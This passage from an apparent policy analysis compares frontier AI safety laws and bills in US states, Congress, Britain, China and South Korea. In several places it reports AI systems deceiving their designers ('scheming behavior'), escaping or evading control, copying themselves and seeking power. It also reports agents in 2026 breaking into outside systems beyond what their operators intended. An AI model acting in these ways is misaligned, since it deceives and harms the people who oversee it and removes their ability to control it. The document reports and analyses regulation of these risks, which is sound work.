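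- Cities and counties may not regulate frontier models at all. California blocks only certain local rules on managing catastrophic risk.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the last provision as preempting local AI regulation, but the statute mentions only frontier models, so Chicago could still regulate ordinary hiring software.

Other Illinois bills borrowed even more from California. The *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, a House bill, used the formal title of California's SB 53 and proposed a public computing resource called ILCompute, named after California's CalCompute. A draft published by the Illinois General Assembly repeats California's finding about future risks from smaller companies' models. The *AI Safety Measures Act*, a Senate bill with the same title as SB 315, went back to the Assignments Committee on 22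 May, the day after the Senate passed SB 315.

### The annual audits

Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls Illinois the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier models. Wiener had dropped a similar requirement from SB 53. The Illinois audits start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

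The developer hires the auditor each year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the audit's result. The auditor must have or have access to technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. The developer must provide all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It can, however, require the auditor to read sensitive documents on its premises and take no notes.

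The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

The law requires an audit of compliance with one section, which contains the rules on frameworks, transparency reports and truthful statements, so the term "safety audit" overstates what is checked. An auditor can find that a developer skipped a test it had promised to run, but does not have to decide whether the test was any good or whether the model is safe to release. A company with a lax framework could follow it fully and pass. The duty to report incidents is in a different section, so the auditor checks it only indirectly, through what the framework says about handling incidents.

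SB 53 and the RAISE Act require a developer to follow its framework, but outsiders have few ways to check whether it does. A compliance audit helps address this. The framework requirement in Illinois begins on 1 January 2028, a year after the rest of the act takes effect, but the delay makes little difference to companies that already publish a framework under California's law.

### The three laws side by side

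| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | SB 53, signed September 2025 | RAISE Act, signed December 2025, amended March 2026 | SB 315, signed July 2026 |
| Catastrophic risk: people killed or seriously injured | More than 50 | More than 50 | More than 50 |
| Catastrophic risk: property damage | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
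| Large frontier developer | Over $500 million in revenue | Over $500 million in revenue | Over $500 million in revenue |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
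| Registration | No | At least every two years | At least every year |
| Outside audits | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection in the act | Yes | No | Yes |

The common definition lets a developer carry out one assessment of catastrophic risk for all three states. The rules for reporting incidents are less uniform, so a company whose model is available across the country has to be ready to report within 72 hours, even where California allows more time.

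A handful of models exceed 10^26 operations today, according to Mondaq, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The laws will therefore cover many more models without any change in wording, although smaller developers will have only the lighter duties.

John Bailey compared the three laws in October in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank that generally favours free markets. He calls compulsory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can, and argues that it holds developers to their safety commitments. The pace of change is a good reason to let developers write their own frameworks, but it supports the fixed compute threshold less well, because the threshold is itself a detailed rule that will become outdated. Holding developers to their commitments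 also depends on someone checking, and so far only Illinois requires an outsider to do that.

New York and Illinois both allow for compliance through federal rules under certain conditions. New York's office may accept federal incident reporting in place of its own if the federal standards are at least equivalent. Illinois would let a developer satisfy the whole act by following federal rules, but only if those rules also required independent audits.

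## Catastrophic risk in bills before the US Congress

New York and Illinois both made some allowance for developers that follow equivalent federal rules, but those rules do not exist yet. Congress had not passed a federal AI law by mid-October 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Members of Congress had published three detailed proposals by then, and the AI company Anthropic was circulating a fourth.

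Federal law already contains one definition of catastrophic risk. It comes from the defence authorisation act of December 2022, describes a setback to civilisation worldwide, and creates duties only for officials. Three of the four newer proposals instead use California's figures of 50 people and $1 billion, and would also override much of California's law.

| | Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Great American AI Act | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
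|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made public | September 2025 | June 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026, by the press |
| Main term | Adverse AI incident | Catastrophic risk | Catastrophic risk | Imminent enumerated risk |
| Deaths or serious injuries | No figure | More than 50 | More than 50 | More than 50 |
| Damage | No figure | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| Compute threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^25 in the company's June proposals |
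| Strongest measure | No deployment without federal testing | Fines and court orders for breaking the rules | Commerce can suspend a model | A judge can suspend a model |
| State law | No provision | Overrides laws on model development for three years | Overrides laws on three subjects, with no end date | Overrides laws on the same three subjects |

### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced their bill on 29 September 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53. The text, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), never mentions "catastrophic risk". It defines an "adverse AI incident" as one that involves any of the following, or an attempt at one of them:

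- a "loss-of-control scenario";
- a risk that a foreign adversary or terrorist group will turn the system into a weapon;
- a threat to the safety or reliability of critical infrastructure;
- a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets;
- "scheming behavior", in which a system deceives its designers or operators.

No state definition of catastrophic risk includes labour markets or competition. The International AI Safety Report would call those systemic risks.

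The definition of loss of control is also very broad. One of its seven alternatives is a system behaving contrary to its designers' or operators' instructions. Read literally, this covers a shop's chatbot that recommends a rival's product after the shop told it not to. Such breadth would do less harm here than in a law that prohibited these incidents, because the term is mainly a guide to what government testers should look for.

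The developer's duties depend on compute instead. Anyone who develops an AI system with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Deploying a system without taking part would be illegal and carry a fine of at least $1 million a day, whereas the state laws set maximum penalties. A developer that cooperated could still release its model after a bad test result.

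The bill's strongest language describes what the programme must study. The programme would help Congress determine whether AI could "pose existential threats to humanity", and would draw up options for managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". The senators define superintelligence more narrowly than Trump's order of September 2026, under which "Super Intelligence" includes spam filters. They define it as AI that can work independently for long periods, match people at most tasks and potentially modify itself to escape control.

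The Secretary of Energy could propose a replacement for the 10^26 threshold, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a resolution approving it. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026, two days after Trump signed his order on covered frontier models. Two more members from each party joined them. They released the draft for public comment before formal introduction (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

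The discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act brought the states' term "catastrophic risk" into a bipartisan federal proposal. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* lists the term among those the draft defines, and Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) gives its thresholds as more than 50 people or more than $1 billion.

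According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft's definition of catastrophic risk largely follows the three state laws but does not require the harm to come from a "single incident". A developer might therefore have to add together deaths from unconnected incidents. The Forum also found that a critical safety incident would not have to involve actual harm. However, the draft leaves out the state laws' item on models that deceive their developers.

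Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish frameworks, much as they do in California, and hire an independent verification organisation, a private auditor licensed by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Unlike an Illinois auditor, it would also judge whether the framework itself was good enough.

For three years, the draft would stop states from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. It would not affect rules on the use of AI or general laws. The Future of Privacy Forum expected it to most affect SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

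In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged that, as written, it would do more harm than good because it would preempt state law.

### The definition in the FRONTIER Act

Seven weeks later the same six members introduced the draft's rules on frontier models as a separate bill, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), restores the "single incident" requirement and repeats most of California's definition of catastrophic risk word for word.

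| Part of the definition | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of risk | "Foreseeable and material" | Same |
| Link to the harm | "Materially contribute" | Same |
| Scale of harm | More than 50 people or $1 billion, in one incident | Same |
| Weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear | Adds "cyber weapon" |
| Help with weapons | "Expert-level assistance" | Assistance "that is not publicly available" |
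| Acts by a model alone | Cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft | Same |
| Evading control | Developer or user | Same |
| Exclusions | Public information, lawful federal activity, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute | Same |

The change to the weapons clause matters more. California's definition probably leaves out cyberattacks that people direct with a model's help, but under the FRONTIER Act, malicious code from a model might count as help with a cyber weapon. The other change replaces a test of how expert the advice is with a test of whether it is available elsewhere. Advice below expert level could therefore count if it is not, while an expert summary of public research might not count.

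The bill also broadens the definition of "critical safety incident", reversing much of Wiener's late narrowing of it. Developers would have to report any theft of a frontier model's weights and any loss of control, even if nobody was hurt. They would have 72 hours to do so, as in New York and Illinois, instead of the 15 days in the June draft.

A developer would count as a large frontier developer if it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development, both over three years. A laboratory that earned $120 million and spent $2 billion in that time would qualify, although its revenue would be far below California's threshold of $500 million a year. Large frontier developers would have to publish a framework, pay for a yearly audit of whether they followed it, and register with the Commerce Department. Only "very large" developers, with more than $5 billion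 in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would need a licensed organisation to judge whether the framework was adequate.

A Commerce official could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. The official must set them to cover the developers whose work presents catastrophic risk, but could not lower the compute threshold if dangerous models came to need less compute.

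### "Acceptable" and "imminent" catastrophic risk

The FRONTIER Act uses California's term in two further tests. The first, "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", is the standard for the licensed organisations. Mitigation is acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both.

Suppose an assessor estimates a one in 100,000 chance each year that a model will enable an epidemic with a million deaths, an expected loss of ten lives a year. If the assessor also expects the model's medical uses to save 100 lives a year, the risk is acceptable when only expected lives are compared. Someone who thinks a small chance of a million deaths is much worse than ten separate deaths would disagree, and the bill does not settle the question. The result also depends on estimates that nobody can make with much confidence, and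 the developer has an incentive to be optimistic about the benefits.

An organisation that found weaknesses would recommend corrections, and the developer would have 14 days to describe its response. The bill sets no fine for rejecting the recommendations, but it requires the Commerce Department to write rules on when correction is compulsory.

Under the second test, "imminent catastrophic risk", the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. No state law now in force gives officials such a power. A provisional order could last up to 45 days, during which courts could review it only on constitutional grounds. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it. Violators would face penalties of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators could face up to ten years in prison.

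The definition of this second test is flawed because it covers a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is itself only a chance of harm. On a literal reading, a foreseeable risk that exists today is "present" even if no harm could follow for years. The drafters presumably meant that the harm had to be close. A standard this loose is adequate for California's disclosure duties, but it only weakly limits a power to shut down a product.

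The bill would bar any other official, "including the President", from restricting a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. CNA reported that the government had forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. If the bill had been law and officials had given such a risk as their reason, they would have had to follow its procedure.

### Anthropic's draft bill

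Politico reported on 16 October that Anthropic's representatives had been showing lawmakers a bill of their own, and the company confirmed it. According to CNA, the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the scale set in California's law. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls, a shorter list than California's.

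Commerce officials would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, whereas the FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary act first and defend the decision later. Bullock called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Requiring a judge's approval protects companies from arbitrary orders but adds a delay that could matter if a model were already causing harm.

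Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* reported that a company spokesperson told AFP developers would also have to test their models, publish the results and submit to outside evaluation. An evaluator who found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department.

Anthropic said the bill was based on its policy framework from June. In the framework, Anthropic (2026) recommended a definition of catastrophic risk in line with SB 53's, but a compute threshold of 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's. The duties would have applied only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly AI research spending. The framework also listed automated research as a risk category because it could speed up the other risks. The reported grounds for blocking a model do not include that category.

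Anthropic's draft bill would override state and local rules on risk disclosures, outside audits and incident reports, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. Yeni Şafak said this contradicts the company's June statement that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law". That is true only if the bill is weaker than the federal law Anthropic called for, which had to be at least as strict as the strongest measures in its own framework.

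### Federal adoption and the loss of state laws

Congress can override state AI laws, which Trump's executive order of December 2025 could not repeal. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. The later proposals are narrower and would add federal duties in exchange for overriding state laws.

If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, California's definition of "catastrophic risk" would have legal force throughout the country, but many of the state duties that legislators wrote it for would become unenforceable. The bill also uses the term to define two of the three subjects that states could no longer regulate, which are disclosures and audits concerning catastrophic risks. The third is incident reporting.

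Some state provisions would probably survive. Whistleblower protection is not among the forbidden subjects, so California could keep its protection for employees and the second copy of the definition, which is in its Labor Code. State attorneys general could also receive federal reports and sue under the federal act.

The act would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers, so how much other state law would survive depends partly on the meaning of "new". A state might argue that duties already in force when the act passed were not new. But the ban covers enforcement as well as adoption, which suggests that the drafters also had existing statutes in mind.

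If the bill does preempt existing state laws, there could be a gap before federal rules replace them. The bill sets no delay for preemption but gives developers a year to publish their federal frameworks. If it became law on 1 January 2027, California might be unable to enforce its framework rules throughout 2027, while the federal ones would not yet apply.

If Commerce raised the compute threshold to 10^27 operations, it could create a longer-lasting gap in incident reporting. The developer of a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations would no longer have to report incidents to the federal government. States could not require the reports instead, because the part of the preemption clause on incident reporting covers AI models of any size.

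Supporters of preemption mostly argue that differing state laws would make the US less competitive. Representative Erin Houchin, who backed both House proposals, warned of "falling behind China through a patchwork of fifty different state laws". The three frontier laws share the same definition and compute threshold, so they are a poor example of a patchwork, but a single federal rule would remove their remaining differences.

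Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports critics' objection that preemption under the June draft would turn a minimum set by the states into a federal maximum. The three-year limit partly answered this objection, because states could have legislated again afterward if the federal rules proved weak. The FRONTIER Act would preempt fewer kinds of state law but has no such limit, so states would have to wait for Congress to change the law.

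### Status of the proposals

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, and LegisLetter's *S. 2938* still listed that referral as its latest action in June 2026. The Great American AI Act never got past a discussion draft. The FRONTIER Act has been a formal bill since 23 July. Anthropic's text was still a company proposal in October, when Congress was out of session until after the November elections.

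The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not passed both chambers by then lapses, and its supporters must introduce it again.

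## Official wording in Britain, China and South Korea

At the end of November 2026, Britain, like the United States at federal level, had no statute on frontier AI. China had official guidance that described many of the same dangers, and South Korea had a law in force that included a compute threshold.

### "Frontier AI" in the British papers of 2023

The British government prepared several papers on frontier AI for the Bletchley summit. The Government Office for Science wrote one of them after consulting more than 50 experts (GO-Science, 2023). It used what it called "the government's chosen definition" of frontier AI, which is nearly the same as the main part of the definition in the Bletchley Declaration. Britain, the host, evidently supplied the core of the wording that 28 countries signed. The declaration also covers narrow AI systems, which the British definition did not mention.

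The UK government's discussion paper *Frontier AI* went further than the declaration on catastrophe but had less official standing. It opens with a note that it does not represent a policy position of the government. A forum post, *UK Government publishes “Frontier AI”*, reproduces its passage on loss of control. *Frontier AI* says many experts feared that such a loss could be "permanent and catastrophic". It says this would require AI systems to gain or be given some control over systems with significant impacts, "such as military or financial systems", and calls it a "hypothetical and hotly disputed risk". The declaration does not mention this condition or describe the risk as hypothetical or disputed.

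### The promised bill

Labour won the general election of July 2024 and promised a law in its first King's Speech, in which the monarch reads out the government's plans for legislation. Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech* (2026) quotes the only line on the subject, which said the government would seek to "place requirements on those working to develop the most powerful artificial intelligence models". Like a compute threshold, the line identifies developers by the power of their models and mentions no danger, but it gives no number.

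Britain originally planned a narrow AI bill that would have required companies to submit their models to the government's AI institute for testing, according to Mediafax's June 2025 report *Marea Britanie amână reglementarea inteligenței artificiale și plănuiește o lege mai cuprinzătoare*. Ministers postponed it to stay in line with the Trump administration and avoid discouraging investment. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, wanted to introduce a broader bill, also covering copyright, in the next session of Parliament. Computer Weekly complained that by March 2026 there was still no bill or consultation.

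The reported reason for the delay is stronger evidence of American influence than anything known about the drafting of the Paris statement. But it comes from the press, and the government had another motive for waiting because musicians and other artists were fighting its copyright plans.

### From "safety" to "security"

Kyle announced the AI Safety Institute's new name, the AI Security Institute, at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, three days after Britain declined to sign the Paris statement. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the name better reflected the institute's focus on "serious AI risks with security implications". His examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse.

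The government also said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" but on "the most serious risks posed by the technology", according to the official statement quoted in GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*. At about the same time, discrimination was removed from the main list in the EU's draft Code of Practice.

Officials played down the change. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said its focus "from the start has been on security", Fortune (2025) reported. Kyle said its work "won't change", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The same article quotes critics who saw a move away from safety and towards national security. If Hogarth was right, the new name mostly described work the institute was already doing, and the critics lost the chance that it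 might later do more on bias.

The new name did not exclude loss of control. In a written statement of 24 February, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), the government cited the International AI Safety Report's warning that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people. "Security" therefore has a wider meaning in the British name than in Trump's order of June 2026, which addresses only human threats. It also covers much smaller harms than California's "catastrophic risk". Fraud against one person is a security matter on Kyle's list, but the loss would be far below California's $1 billion threshold.

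### British law at the end of 2026

The subject returned to Parliament after AI agents broke into outside systems in the summer of 2026. On 7 September, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told the House of Commons that agents had taken "consequential actions beyond what their operators intended" (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). Among these he included incidents that the AI Security Institute itself had reported.

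Three weeks later the government still relied on existing law. Lord Wood, answering a written question about the dangers of superintelligent AI, said on the government's behalf that most AI systems are regulated "at the point of use by our existing regulators" (Goldsmith and Wood, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). Under this approach, a medical regulator can check a hospital's diagnostic tool. The approach is less suited to the summer's incidents, several of which happened while companies were testing their models, before there was a customer or a use to regulate.

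Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill in September to ban artificial superintelligence. The campaign group ControlAI drafted it. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes its definition of a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage the country's security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities. The definition makes loss of control a legal test and does not require a minimum number of deaths. But the bill had no government backing and was unlikely to get much further than its second reading, scheduled for 13 November, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

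The term "loss of control" is more likely to enter British law through a government bill, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. On 12 October Narayan announced plans to amend it to help protect organisations from "loss-of-control" risks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. The plans included the reporting of serious incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute told ITPro, in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, that they contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She added that only the operators of essential services, the likely victims, might have to report incidents.

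On 18 November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in Britain's AI arrangements in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The first is "missing definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds". Three years earlier, Britain had put "frontier AI" into an international declaration without deciding how much harm from it was acceptable. The committee also noted that the AI Security Institute is not a regulator and sees new models only if companies cooperate. According to Infosecurity Magazine, that cooperation had already failed once, when the Trump administration temporarily blocked testing bodies outside the United States from examining the leading models.

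Prime Minister Andy Burnham used stronger language on 30 November. His core principle, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), is that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He warned of a "dangerous tipping point" if AI began to build its successors without people, and proposed an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, for Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The compact would cover human control, openness about risks, independent checks and beneficial uses.

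Andy Burnham read a parliamentary committee part of a letter he had just received from the AI Security Institute, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The institute was "highly uncertain" but believed that capabilities could advance faster than "the ability to oversee and control them". It also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

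British legislation has not kept up with these statements. The only bill in Burnham's announcement was the cyber bill. His office described the bill's rules on essential services, data centres and reporting attacks within 24 hours, but did not mention the amendments on loss of control.

### China's two frameworks

Less than a year after signing the Bletchley Declaration, China published a fuller account of the dangers in its AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, a national standards committee for cybersecurity, released the framework on 9 September 2024 and supplied an English translation, *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024). "Safety" in the title translates *anquan*, which can also mean "security".

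Version 1.0 lists loss of control as an ethical risk, using the phrase *tuoli kongzhi* (脱离控制), "escaping control". It raises the possibility of AI obtaining outside resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware, seeking power and competing with humans for control. The governments at Bletchley had removed a milder version of this idea from their October draft.

The framework's passage on weapons closely resembles the definition in Biden's Executive Order 14110. It covers risks to national security, the economy and public health, including AI that makes it easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and it adds missiles to the list. It calls these risks *yanzhong* (严重), "serious", as Biden's order does, rather than *zainanxing* (灾难性), "catastrophic".

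The Chinese government released version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 15 September 2025. *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025) reports that the government drafted the text with research organisations and leading companies. Version 2.0 made *fangfan shikong* (防范失控), "preventing loss of control", part of one of the framework's governing principles, whereas version 1.0 had treated escape from control only as a possible future risk. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the new version also gives technical recommendations for each stage of a system's life.

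The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, found a "deeper discussion of catastrophic risks" in version 2.0 of the framework. "Catastrophic" is the think tank's description. The passage it quotes from the framework refers specifically to "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons".

In that phrase, "loss of control" means that the state has lost control of dangerous knowledge. This could happen if a terrorist group learned from a chatbot how to make a nerve agent, even though the chatbot obeyed its user throughout. *Shikong*, like "loss of control" in English, can also describe an AI system that stops obeying anyone, so a count of how often the term appears would overstate China's concern with runaway AI.

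Version 2.0 lists both dangers among many others. According to the Carnegie Endowment, it also covers changing attitudes to employment, fertility and education, the erosion of people's capacity for independent learning, and emotional dependence on AI. Recital 110 of the EU AI Act contains a similar mixture, but China has no equivalent of the shorter list in the EU's Code of Practice.

The framework does not bind companies. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes version 1.0 as a governance "toolbox" rather than a new binding law, and its main value as preparation for more detailed rules. Version 2.0 is also guidance. China's best-known binding rules on AI, the 2023 interim measures on generative AI services, deal mainly with illegal content, training data, personal information and labels on AI output. An amendment to the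 Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls in general terms for better monitoring and assessment of AI risks. Neither the measures nor the amendment creates a legal category for catastrophic risk or loss of control.

Companies may still take the guidance seriously, because the Cyberspace Administration of China, which organised the release of version 1.0, also enforces binding rules on AI services. They have reason to read the framework as a sign of what the regulator may require next.

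### South Korea's compute threshold

South Korea's AI Basic Act passed in December 2024 and took effect on 22 January 2026. CoinGeek's *South Korea AI Act comes into force with safety measures* (2026) describes its purpose as advancing national competitiveness in AI while ensuring ethical standards and public trust. The legislature therefore covered growth and safety in one law from the start, and had no separate safety law to weaken when other governments changed course. The EU's duties for models with systemic risk had applied since August 2025, although CoinGeek calls the Korean act the first law to set safety requirements for high-performance frontier systems.

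The act has separate rules for powerful systems and for sensitive uses. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* explains that Article 32 covers "high-performance" AI, a term from the act's implementing decree, while Articles 33 to 35 cover "high-impact" AI. A system is high-impact if it may significantly affect or endanger "human life, bodily safety, or fundamental rights", as translated in FairNow's *What is the South Korea AI Basic Act?*. The listed uses include health care, energy supply, nuclear materials and hiring decisions. One system can fall into both categories. The division resembles the EU's distinction between "systemic risk" and "high-risk".

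Article 32 requires the operator of a high-performance system to identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the system's life, and to set up a risk management system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, according to IAPP's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*. A draft notice from the science ministry added detail on incident management and reporting deadlines, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*.

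The act left the compute threshold to the decree, which sets it at 10^26 total operations, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). The ministry said it had considered foreign rules, including the American threshold of the same size. Some English accounts, including the Stimson Center's, mistakenly give the figure as operations per second. That speed would be ten million times that of the 10,000-chip cluster in the earlier examples.

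Exceeding the compute threshold may not be enough to bring a model under the Korean rules. The US government's International Trade Administration lists two further criteria, state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, which the EU would presume to have high-impact capabilities, is well below the Korean threshold. A model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations could also fall outside the Korean rules once its technology was no longer state of the art, but it would remain a frontier model under California law.

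When the act took effect, the government believed that no existing model met the test, according to a Korea Herald report quoted in Slashdot's *South Korea Launches Landmark Laws To Regulate AI*. Outside analysts thought a handful of models had already passed 10^26 operations. The extra criteria might explain the difference, although the largest models would presumably count as state of the art. Developers' secrecy about their compute totals might also explain it. If the government was right, Article 32 applied to no one at first.

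The act does not mention catastrophe. Article 32 refers to "risks" and "safety incidents" without specifying types of weapons, a number of deaths or a sum of money, and "high-performance" describes the system rather than the harm it might do. The ministry can therefore use its notices to adapt the duty to new dangers, but a developer reading only the statute could not tell whether to focus on biological weapons or on ordinary errors that affect millions of users.

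### The three approaches compared

| | Britain | China | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main text | Government papers and statements | AI Safety Governance Framework | AI Basic Act and its decree |
| Term for powerful systems | "Frontier AI" | No separate category with a threshold | "High-performance AI" |
| Loss of control | Named, most strongly in November 2026 | Named in both versions | Not named |
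| Mass-casualty weapons | Named | Named | Not named |
| Compute threshold | None | None | 10^26 operations |
| Legal duties for developers | None | None from the framework | Risk management and incident response |

In Britain, China and South Korea, the texts with the most explicit wording have the least legal force. One likely reason is that a prime minister or a standards committee can warn of runaway AI without defining it, while legislators who name a danger in a statute must decide what counts as that danger and who is responsible for it. California's SB 53 shows that a law can be both explicit and binding, since it lists evasion of control and attaches duties to it.

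An advantage of the Korean approach is that the government can apply Article 32 without first proving that a model could cause a disaster. However, the law sets no minimum for what a developer must look for. A company that assessed its model for bias and privacy but ignored weapons could argue that it had identified "risks" as the act requires, unless the ministry's more detailed rules specified otherwise.

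## What the terms do in law

In the EU, "systemic risk" names a category of AI models, and only developers of models in that category have the duties in Article 55. California, New York and Illinois instead use training compute and revenue to decide which developers their laws cover, and use "catastrophic risk" to define what those developers must look for, publish and report. A company with a harmless model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would therefore have duties under all three state laws, while a company whose only model was dangerous but took 5 × 10^25 operations to train would have none.

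### The effects of each term

| Effect | EU: systemic risk | California: catastrophic risk | New York: catastrophic risk | Illinois: catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selects who has duties | Yes | No | No | No |
| Sets what developers must assess | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sets what they must publish | Not in Article 55 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Triggers incident reports | For any serious incident with a model in the category | In two of the four kinds of incident | Same as California | Same as California |
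| Makes false public statements punishable | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Protects whistleblowers | No, but general EU rules cover breaches of the Act | Yes | No | Yes |
| Requires developers to reduce the risk | Yes | As far as their own frameworks commit them | Same as California | Same as California |
| Bans dangerous releases | No, but the Commission can restrict a model | No | No | No |

SB 1047 would have gone further than the three state laws by imposing a duty of care and banning the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. No American law now in force contains either provision.

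The EU's AI Act comes closest to the ban proposed in SB 1047. It requires developers to mitigate systemic risk, and Article 93 lets the Commission order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But the developer has to do so only after the Commission orders it, whereas SB 1047's ban would have applied as soon as a model became too dangerous. A court would have decided afterwards whether the developer had misjudged the risk.

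SB 53's rule on false statements depends heavily on the wording of "catastrophic risk". Suppose a Californian developer's chief executive tells a conference that the company tests every model for help with biological weapons, but it did not test the latest one. SB 53 prohibits that statement because it is false and concerns how the company manages catastrophic risk. If the executive falsely claims that the model has no racial bias, SB 53 does not apply, although consumer law might. The full text in AGORA also contains a defence for statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time.

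SB 53's whistleblower protections have narrow coverage, but they help employees who sue. An employee has to show only that reporting the danger contributed to the company's retaliation. The company then has to prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have acted the same way even without the report. The court can order a temporary remedy that stays in force during an appeal, and can make the company pay a successful employee's legal fees.

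### Penalties and enforcers

The table compares the main financial penalties. It includes California's Unfair Competition Law, a general business law that the state has used against OpenAI.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Enforcer | Private right to sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission | None in the Act |
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Attorney General | Whistleblowers only |
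| New York, RAISE Act as amended | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Attorney General | None |
| California, SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10% of the model's training compute cost for a first violation, 30% for later ones | Attorney General | None for victims of a critical harm |
| California, Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 per violation | Attorney General and some local prosecutors | Yes, but not for penalties |

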